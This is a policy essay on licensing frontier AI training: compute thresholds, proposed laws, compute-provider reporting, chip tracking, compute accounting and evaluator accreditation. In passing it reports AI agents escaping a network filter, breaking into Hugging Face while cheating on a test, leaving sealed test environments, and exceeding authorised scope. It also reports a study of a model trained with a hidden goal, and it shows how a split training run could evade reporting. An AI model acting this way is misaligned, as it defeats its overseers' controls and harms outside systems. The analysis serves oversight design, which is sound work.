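Two draft treaties would have banned Meta's training run. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, limits civilian and military models to 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the If Anyone Builds It draft uses the same number. Meta would have reached that limit less than 3% of the way through training. Miotti would let an international agency lift the limit if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely, and the If Anyone Builds It draft would allow exceptions by a two-thirds vote of its agency's council. The If Anyone Builds It draft describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

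| Training compute above | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup> | Developer must show that it has safeguards | Miotti's draft treaty |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | Report and approval before the run | If Anyone Builds It draft treaty |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | Ban on further training of an existing model | If Anyone Builds It draft treaty |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban on training | Both draft treaties |
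| 10<sup>25</sup> | Presumption of systemic risk | EU law |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | Transparency duties, with further duties for large companies | California law; FRONTIER Act (bill) |

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

In December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula, which counts only the parameters in use, gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total and well below the EU threshold. V3 still scored higher than Llama on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report.

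Drafters disagree about whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Miotti expects to lower it as algorithms improve, while Belfield expects it to rise so that it still covers only a few frontier models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, and an increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the head of the agency could change the threshold immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk.

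Much of this disagreement is about which danger the threshold is meant to address. If officials are worried about a known ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall over time, because the compute needed to produce that ability falls. If they are worried about abilities that no model has had before, the threshold can rise as the largest training runs grow, because new abilities are most likely to appear in those runs. A licensing law that covers both dangers needs more than a single compute threshold that only rises.

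Training compute also doesn't account for the computing a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models often do better when they have more time to work through a problem. An authority might license a model after testing it with a budget of ten dollars per task, and a customer might then spend a thousand dollars per task and get much more dangerous results. The licence could specify the largest budget tested and require new tests above it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would go further and cap the computing used to run models as well as to train them.

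Another problem is distillation, in which a developer has a large model produce millions of answers and trains a small one to imitate them. The small model learns some of the large one's abilities with far less compute of its own. The AI Act's recitals would count the compute used to generate training data, but not the compute used to train the large model. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages.

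A capability trigger would depend on what the model can do. Any model that broke into a set number of simulated company networks, for instance, would need a licence, even if a start-up had trained it cheaply. This trigger is more closely related to the danger than compute is, but officials can apply it only after training, and a poor test may miss the ability. The two triggers therefore work better together. Developers whose training compute passed a threshold could have to notify the authority and run tests, and the authority could use the results to set the conditions of the licence.

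*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that such thresholds usually say little about who may use the model, and that limits on capability alone would not stop a model from going rogue. An authority would also have to examine the model's behavior. A model with modest hacking skills that ignores its instructions may be harder to license than a more skilled model that follows them.

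### What countries require now

China comes closest to requiring permission to release a model. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies apply through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration and wait for acceptance before launching. The administration had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

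China calls this a filing rather than a licence, but it works much like a licence because a company cannot launch without acceptance. The assessment is mostly about content. Under the accompanying technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought not to answer, many of them on politically forbidden subjects. The measures exempt research and internal use that does not reach the Chinese public. They therefore show that a state can check hundreds of services before release, but provide little evidence about whether it could judge the risk of losing control of a model during training.

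The US has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets developers voluntarily share models with the government before release. His administration has also used a compulsory power at least once. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports a statement by two members of Congress that the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of the models' cyber abilities. Export controls often work through licences, but they are meant to control who gets a technology and give officials no general right to inspect training.

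In 2024 a group of US senators proposed stronger oversight in a bill *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* in the Commerce Department, but it never became law. The main current bills and drafts differ on who would have to act to stop a model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would register with the Commerce Department, and only the organisations that check them would need licences. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's draft bill sets a similar threshold for harm but would give the government less power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the department would have to persuade a federal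 judge to stop the model.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which the two members introduced in July, would require developers to maintain a way to shut their models down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Asianet Newsable reports that the act would apply to models trained with more than $100 million of computing, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A dollar threshold is easy to understand, but it covers fewer dangerous models as chips get cheaper.

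The closest thing to a licensing bill is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Advanced models would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The sponsors' definition includes models that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so a prosecutor might argue that it already covers some products on sale. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Representative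 Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place.

None of these bills had become law by the start of December. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

OpenAI stopped and restarted its own work several times in 2026, and these episodes show what a licensing authority would have had to decide. Axios reported in August, in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face", that after the attack on Hugging Face the company had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning intended for deployment on its latest models. To make this decision in OpenAI's place, an authority would have needed the logs of the attack, a list of which training runs had stopped and which had not, and a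 description of what the agents in the remaining runs could reach.

OpenAI also decided when to restart. "Path to Astra" (September 2026) says the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, two days after OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack. An authority would have wanted to know what OpenAI had changed and whether outsiders had tried and failed to defeat the new controls. Two days would have been very little time to read the reports and check.

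On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, two days after classifying it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Axios reported in "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools" that only a small group of testers would get its full abilities. OpenAI again set the conditions for the release. To license it, an authority would have needed to know how long skilled attackers had tried to get around the restrictions and how well OpenAI had protected the model's weights.

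On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs". OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The incident suggests that the controls in place after the August restart were incomplete. An authority might have found the gap by testing the filter, but it might easily have missed it.

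Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. An authority would have needed to know how often and how far the model exceeded that scope, and whether OpenAI's staff were still using it. The last question is the most important, because a developer can keep using a model internally after shelving its release.

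OpenAI made costly decisions in favour of caution without a licence, and its engineers knew more about the models than any official could have. A company can always stop on its own, so the main effect of a licence would have been to make OpenAI convince someone outside the company before it restarted.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power probably could not have stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Secretary of Commerce would have had to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and a model that sometimes exceeds its instructions may not meet that test. A licensing authority could have refused permission until OpenAI showed that it had fixed the problem.

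### Arguments over licensing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Later that year, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, called licensing a "colossally dumb idea" and argued that large companies were exaggerating the danger to avoid competing with open models. Rules that are expensive to follow would favor established companies over new ones that cannot afford to comply.

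Belfield answers that a compute threshold spares smaller companies, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what a frontier training run costs. He also assumed in 2024 that only a few companies would carry out such runs, once or twice a year each. That assumption is out of date. OpenAI alone released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had planned GPT-6.1 for October, so the authority and the companies would have more work than he expected. The FRONTIER Act reduces the burden by requiring ongoing independent assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. This protects challengers, but it also exempts a company that has spent $10 billion on models and still has little revenue.

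President Trump makes nearly the opposite complaint. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him asking when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He and Ng could both be right, but only about different laws. A licence that required a lot of paperwork but rarely blocked releases would favour the largest companies, while one that regularly blocked releases would hurt them most.

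Blaze Media's *Bern notice* objects to the Sanders and Casar bill partly on the grounds that the US government runs complicated institutions badly, citing losses at the Postal Service and the Amtrak railway. The article admits that these losses prove very little about AI. Its more serious objection is that an agency that decides which models go ahead could reward a president's friends and punish his critics. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders, published reasons for its decisions and a right to challenge them in court would reduce this risk, though an applicant may lose months even if it wins.

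Deadlines are usually proposed to keep officials from taking too long over licences, but the state must also decide what happens when officials miss one. If applications are then approved automatically, an understaffed authority will license models it has not reviewed. If they are refused automatically, it can halt an industry by accident. Automatic approval seems reasonable for changes to a model that officials have already tested, but much too risky for the first release of a more capable one.

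American developers might also argue that a licensing requirement violates the First Amendment, because courts have treated some computer code as speech and are very suspicious of rules that require permission to speak. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that approval rules would survive because their procedures give developers enough protection. That argument is plausible for a model with tools that can attack a hospital, but less certain for publishing a file of weights, which looks more like speech.

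Open-weight models also pose practical difficulties for licensing. When Meta released Llama 3.1, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models should be safer because more people can examine them. Licensing would slow publication and might make it impossible for small teams. The main argument for licensing these models is that publication cannot be undone. But if a developer in another country publishes an equally capable model without a licence, the national rule will only have delayed access to that capability.

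A developer could also move to a country with no licensing law. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) take this risk seriously in *International Governance of Civilian AI* and conclude that domestic regulation is not enough. They propose an international body that would certify countries, and certified countries would restrict trade with the rest. Belfield would make access to advanced chips depend on accepting oversight, and data centres could support that oversight by reporting large training runs. Either approach would make relocation less attractive, but both need the agreement of the few countries that make the chips or buy most of the products.

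Some people think licensing is too weak. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would not allow ordinary licensing of the largest training runs, on the premise that superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it under present conditions. A licensing authority that demanded convincing evidence about loss of control might end up close to this position, since evaluations cannot yet supply that evidence. It would have to refuse the most capable models until better tests existed, or license them under strict containment and accept some risk. Legislators should make that choice in the statute, because otherwise it will fall to officials who face a deadline and a company that has already spent billions.

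## Duties on compute providers

A licensing authority can examine only the developers that apply to it. A developer that does not apply still needs chips, and it has to rent them unless it owns enough. If compute providers must report their largest users, the authority gets an independent record to compare with the developer's own, much as a tax office compares the income workers declare with what their employers report paying them.

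Large clusters are also hard to hide. Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. A training run of 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, six times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk, would occupy about 19,000 chips for 90 days. With cooling and networking, they might draw 27 megawatts, roughly as much as 20,000 American homes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to make many separate sites work as one.

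### What a provider would have to do

A compute provider's basic duty is to identify its customers. Cloud companies have no uniform practice for this and normally ask for little more than an email address and a means of payment, according to comments summarised in the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A stricter law would require proof that the customer exists and that the person opening the account may act for it. A front company can pass that check, so the provider would also have to record the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer.

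Providers would report to the national authority any customer who uses more than a set amount of computing. They can calculate this amount without reading the customer's code, by multiplying the hours billed by the speed of the chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommends a threshold that the government can adjust, so that it applies to frontier developers and not to other customers. Providers would also keep logs of which chips each customer used, when they used them, and how much data passed between the chips.

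The most intrusive duty is to refuse or cut off an unlicensed run. Before supplying chips above a set threshold, a provider could ask for a licence number and check it with the authority. It should not have to judge whether the model is dangerous, which it is badly placed to do. A mistaken cut-off could take a hospital's software offline, so the authority's order should name the cluster to stop, and the statute should protect a provider that obeys in good faith.

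### The proposal of 2024

The US came close to imposing several of these duties. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Commerce Department to propose customer identification rules for cloud companies. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers and moved on before investigators could trace them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a requirement to report on AI training, and in January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders.

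American providers would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and make their foreign resellers do the same. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024) notes that the checks would have covered beneficial owners. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a large model with abilities useful in cyberattacks. The Secretary of Commerce could have restricted accounts linked to particular countries or people. A provider with a good anti-abuse programme could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

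Trump's revocation of Biden's order (White House, 2025) removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order survived, and the Federal Register (2026) still listed it in March among the steps presidents had taken against foreign hackers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed the rule as proposed but not final in March 2025, and the department does not appear to have finalized it since.

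Even if the rule had been finished, it would have suited an AI treaty poorly because it covered only foreign customers. A Californian developer could have rented any amount of computing power without the provider having to report it.

### Export controls reach rented chips

Since October 2022 the US has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. But according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could apparently rent time on them in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers.

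An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies that are based, or have their ultimate parent, in China, Macau or 21 countries under US arms embargoes.

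The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100 chips. At the working speed assumed above, 750 chips would take just over a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the limit is low by the standards of frontier training.

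Much of the rule consists of customer checks. The supplier has to find out whom the data centre serves. If the data centre cannot or will not say, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers should keep records of the data centre's own checks, including checks on who owns or controls its customers. The rule also covers a permitted customer that trains models for a restricted one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chips already in place can come under the rule if their use changes. Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's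 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Duties to identify customers and keep records are therefore no longer hypothetical, but the rule classifies customers by where their parent company is based, so a French developer could rent 50,000 chips in Norway for a reckless experiment without triggering the data centre limit.

The rule may not survive in court, either. The department previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. It also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the department can impose all of the rule. A State party would be safer with a statute that expressly covers computing as a service.

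American policy has also moved in both directions within a single year. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. In March, Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* reported that the Commerce Department had dropped a draft rule that would have required permits for AI chip exports to any country. The draft would have made buyers of medium-sized clusters disclose how they used them and admit American inspectors, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. An AI treaty could include similar customer checks, but it would need a steadier basis than one country's trade policy. China also has little reason to join a regime whose main tool is meant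 to keep chips from it.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location, and the buyer and seller would update the record at every sale. No government is known to run a complete registry, though Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The leading proposal in Washington is the Chip Security Act. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, in a version that did not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes a duty to equip exported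 chips with a way to track their location or monitor stock.

An electronic location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip uses a secret key to reply. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal can cover a longer round trip in that time. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. Scher and Thiergart explain that the weak point is the key, since anyone who extracts it can reply in the chip's place from somewhere else.

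The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that chip tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but at the end of November it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the US would have to use its tracking software. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, although software that reports an honest owner's chips may not work if a smuggler tampers with them.

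The bill would also accept periodic audits instead of tracking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that audits must be random or at very short notice, or the owner can move the chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the point seems right. A location check also can't show what a chip is computing, so it would support the other duties but not replace any of them.

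### What chemical plants declare

Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest existing model for regulating an industry through declarations. It requires parties to ensure that toxic chemicals are used only for permitted purposes. The convention lists the most important chemicals in three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them, and applies lighter rules to those with wider civilian use.

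| Group | Example | Plant or laboratory declares from about | Exports to countries outside the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams a year | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year (less for some other chemicals) | Banned |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes a year | Importing government must certify the end use |
| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes a year | No special limit |

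A party may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Its companies send their figures to the national authority, which passes them to the OPCW. For Schedules 2 and 3, declarations of the past year's activity are due within 90 days of the year's end, and plans for the coming year 60 days before it starts. Inspectors can then visit plants that exceed a further threshold, which is ten tonnes for thiodiglycol.

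The tiers would transfer well to computing. Operators of the largest linked clusters could have to give advance notice of each run and undergo frequent checks, operators of medium-sized clusters could have to file declarations, and owners of gaming cards could have no duties. The trade limits would also transfer if a treaty banned selling or renting advanced chips to countries outside it.

The convention also has a gap that matters for AI, because its thresholds mostly apply to each plant separately. A company could make 900 kilograms of thiodiglycol at each of five plants and declare none of them. The OPCW partly makes up for this by comparing one country's declared exports with another's declared imports. The two figures often disagree, partly because governments count mixtures differently, so states that want to pool compute reports should agree on the units first.

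### Nuclear bookkeeping

Nuclear accounting is much stricter, since a few kilograms matter. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, and their agreements require each of them to run a national system of accounting for nuclear material. The state divides its facilities into areas, and operators measure what enters and leaves each one. For every period they work out:

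unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The state reports the results of its nuclear material accounting, and the IAEA checks them with its own measurements, seals and cameras. The difference between the recorded and measured amounts is rarely exactly zero, and at a large plant the errors add up. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. In 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that about 206 kilograms were unaccounted for at the Tokai reprocessing plant after 25 years of operation. They later cut the figure to 59 kilograms and attributed the gap to measurement error and plutonium lost in waste, and nobody found evidence of theft.

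Scher and Thiergart describe a similar method for data centres, which they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. The question is whether enough chip-hours remain for a forbidden run:

unaccounted chip-hours = chips × hours in the period − verified chip-hours

A centre with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors verify 95% of them, about 1.1 million hours remain, which is enough for 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is well short of 10<sup>25</sup>, but seven such centres could together reach that level using only their unverified hours. A country with dozens of these centres would therefore need inspectors to verify more than 95% of chip-hours.

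The nuclear precedent is also weakest in the countries that matter most for AI. The treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards on all their civil material, and those five include the US and China, where compute accounting would have to start.

Chips can be reused, unlike chemicals and plutonium. A chip that forecasts the weather on Monday can train a model on Tuesday, whereas a factory that turns thiodiglycol into ink can't later make mustard gas from the same batch. A count of chips therefore gives only an upper limit on what their owner could have done. Computation also leaves no residue, since a chip's working memory is empty once the power is off. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, can wipe a surface and find particles of uranium years after the work stopped. Inspectors of computation would depend on logs made at the time, which is a good reason to have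 the provider keep them and to make later changes detectable.

Unlike a chemical plant's manager, who knows what the plant makes, a cloud provider may see only that a customer rented some machines and kept them busy, particularly if the customer encrypts its work. Power use and data traffic are clues, since chips in a training run normally exchange updates constantly, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out small amounts of text. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could expose a government trying to disguise its work. They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips, for example by giving groups of 128 chips fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else.

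### A run in eight pieces

Suppose the law requires providers to report any customer that uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a quarter. To carry out the run of 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations described above unnoticed, a developer rents from eight unrelated providers. The providers see only chip-hours, so how regulators estimate training compute from a model's size and data doesn't matter here.

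Each provider supplies 7.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a quarter below the reporting threshold, so nobody files a report. This takes about 2,400 chips, which draw a little over three megawatts. Training across distant sites is less efficient, so the developer might waste a fifth of the chips' time and need about 3,000 chips at each site. A provider that counted the wasted time as productive would get a total of 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, still below the threshold.

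Lowering the reporting threshold to 10<sup>24</sup> would force the developer to use more than 60 providers to stay below it. But a company reaches 10<sup>24</sup> by running about 320 chips for three months, so the authority would receive many reports about ordinary businesses, and no single report would show that a large run was under way.

Under pooled reporting, providers report every customer whose compute use exceeds the lower threshold of 10<sup>24</sup>, along with the customer's verified owner, and the participating states add up the totals by owner. The states look further only if an owner's total passes 10<sup>25</sup> in a quarter.

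| How the developer arranges the run | Largest quarterly total for one owner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, all eight providers in the pool | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Caught |
| One owner, three providers in countries outside the pool | 3.75 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Caught |
| One owner, seven providers outside the pool | 7.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Missed |
| Eight front companies with false owners | 7.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Missed |
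| One owner, run spread evenly over seven quarters | 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Missed, unless states keep a running total |

The pool can therefore still work if a few countries are absent, but not if the names in it are false. This makes the beneficial owner the most important entry in the report, and it is probably also the easiest to fake. Logs might still expose the front companies if eight new customers started in the same week and exchanged large amounts of data with each other. The new American rule adds up computing across "linked data centers" that work as a unified whole, but it is less clear how it would treat sites owned by eight unrelated companies and connected only by the customer.

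Pooling would also flag some innocent customers. A company with a popular chatbot could pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a quarter just by answering questions, and the authority would have to ask for logs to check that it wasn't training a model. A 90-day training run may also end before a quarterly report arrives. Monthly reports would help, as would the CWC's practice of declaring plans in advance. Developers that own their clusters would have to report on themselves, without the independent record that an outside provider supplies.

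### Confidentiality, privacy and cost

Developers would object that their use of computing is a trade secret. A competitor could infer from a sudden rise in one company's total that a new model is coming, and a foreign government might pass that information on. The treaty could limit the damage by keeping detailed records with the national authority and sending the pool only each owner's coded identifier and total. Chemical companies have had to accept a similar compromise under the CWC, which has an annex on confidential business information.

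Checking what chips computed is more sensitive than adding up the hours they ran. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to do it. Inspectors could re-run a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it, or secure processors could confirm a claim about a chip's activity without revealing the data. They warn that most of the methods they review need years of development, and that a data centre both sides trust would be hard to achieve. For now, governments would have to rely more on physical access and interviews, which are cruder but available.

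Cost was the most common complaint about the American proposal. Companies told the Commerce Department that compliance would be expensive and that foreign customers might switch to providers elsewhere. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that the checks would divert effort from finding attacks and might not stop skilled hackers such as Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that used valid accounts.

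This criticism applies strongly to a rule that covers every foreigner who rents a server, but less to one limited to large clusters. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, each provider's share of the split run would cost about $10 million. Spending a few hours checking a customer of that size is a small expense, and a customer whose account a hacker had used would notice the bill. Customers would also have less reason to switch providers if most countries with large data centres had the same rule.

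A high threshold would also answer most of the privacy objection, since very few individuals rent hundreds of AI chips. Company records still contain the names of owners and staff, however, and European data protection law restricts what a provider may do with them. The Commerce Department thought its proposal would fit within existing exemptions, but European law accepts a legal obligation as grounds for collecting personal data only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state. European law also generally recognises a foreign authority's order to hand over such data only under an international agreement. A treaty that each party wrote into its own law could satisfy both conditions, but an American regulation alone cannot.

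## Accrediting third-party evaluators

Records from compute providers can show that somebody trained a large model, but not what the model can do. Finding that out requires testing, and few governments employ enough people who can do it, so most would have to rely on accredited outside evaluators.

### From a standard to an accepted result

Other industries use a chain of checks. When a town tests its water for lead, for example, a laboratory measures the lead using a method set out in a standard. An accreditation body has already visited the laboratory to check that it can do this. A neighbouring country that trusts the accreditation body can then accept the result without repeating the test.

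ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish the rules for this chain as the ISO/IEC 17000 series. AI evaluators could fit into the chain roughly as follows.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | A body that tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | A body that inspects how a developer protects its weights |
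| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | An auditor of a developer's risk management |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products | A body that approves a particular version of a model |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | The body that checks all of these |

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must show that its staff can do each test, its equipment gives correct readings and its method measures what it is supposed to. It must also estimate how far off a result could be, deal with anything that threatens its impartiality, protect clients' information and keep records that would let someone else repeat the work. Assessors read the records and watch the staff carry out tests.

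Accreditation covers only the tests on a published list. A laboratory accredited to test water for lead cannot claim accreditation for pesticides, and an AI evaluator could be accredited for cyberattack tests but not for biology tests. An accreditation cycle lasts up to five years, with assessments at least every two years. That is too slow for AI, where a test can become useless within months because models start to pass it easily.

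In 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify a company's AI management system. Such a certificate means that the company has procedures for managing AI risks, not that any particular model is harmless. Governments have not agreed on how to test for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, so there is no agreed method against which to accredit evaluators of those abilities.

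Business groups cited this gap in opposing one of California's new laws on AI auditors. Citizen Portal reports that a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" and warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of questionable quality. She was right about the standards, but developers are already hiring evaluators, and a state can check an evaluator's independence and security before anyone agrees on the best biology test.

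### Competence and access

How much an evaluator can find depends partly on what the developer lets it see. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model and read its answers, failed. One exercise with four teams is too little evidence to measure the value of access, but it suggests that an accredited evaluator who can only question a model could miss something that a less distinguished one with fuller access would find.

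The timing of evaluators' access also matters. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that outside groups tested GPT-5 for several abilities, including deception and cyberattacks. Apollo Research objects in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders often got only the final version, shortly before release. Testing that late could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and neither could a licence required only for public release. Evaluators also learn little from it about the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to be hired for deeper evaluations, but the dates of the incidents support the argument.

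Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have shown that earlier access is possible. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot study in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use themselves. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had not removed anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers can't check redacted passages, so every accredited evaluator should probably have to make a statement like this.

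Deeper access makes the evaluator a target for thieves. A small nonprofit with a copy of a frontier model's weights would need security close to the developer's own. Working on the developer's premises or computers is usually safer, but the developer can then watch which tests the evaluator runs. The accreditation rules could let the evaluator keep its test questions secret until the work is finished, because a developer that knew them in advance could train the model to do well on them.

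### When the test is the danger

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had escaped from cybersecurity tests. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test, and Anthropic's models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, then entered other organisations' systems. An outside firm ran some of the tests in which models reached real systems. Hiring an independent evaluator therefore doesn't remove this risk and may add to it, since an outside firm may know less about the model and have fewer people monitoring it.

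ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires suitable facilities mainly so that dust, heat or vibration does not spoil the result. An AI evaluator also has to protect the outside world from the system it is testing, which makes it more like a laboratory that handles live viruses.

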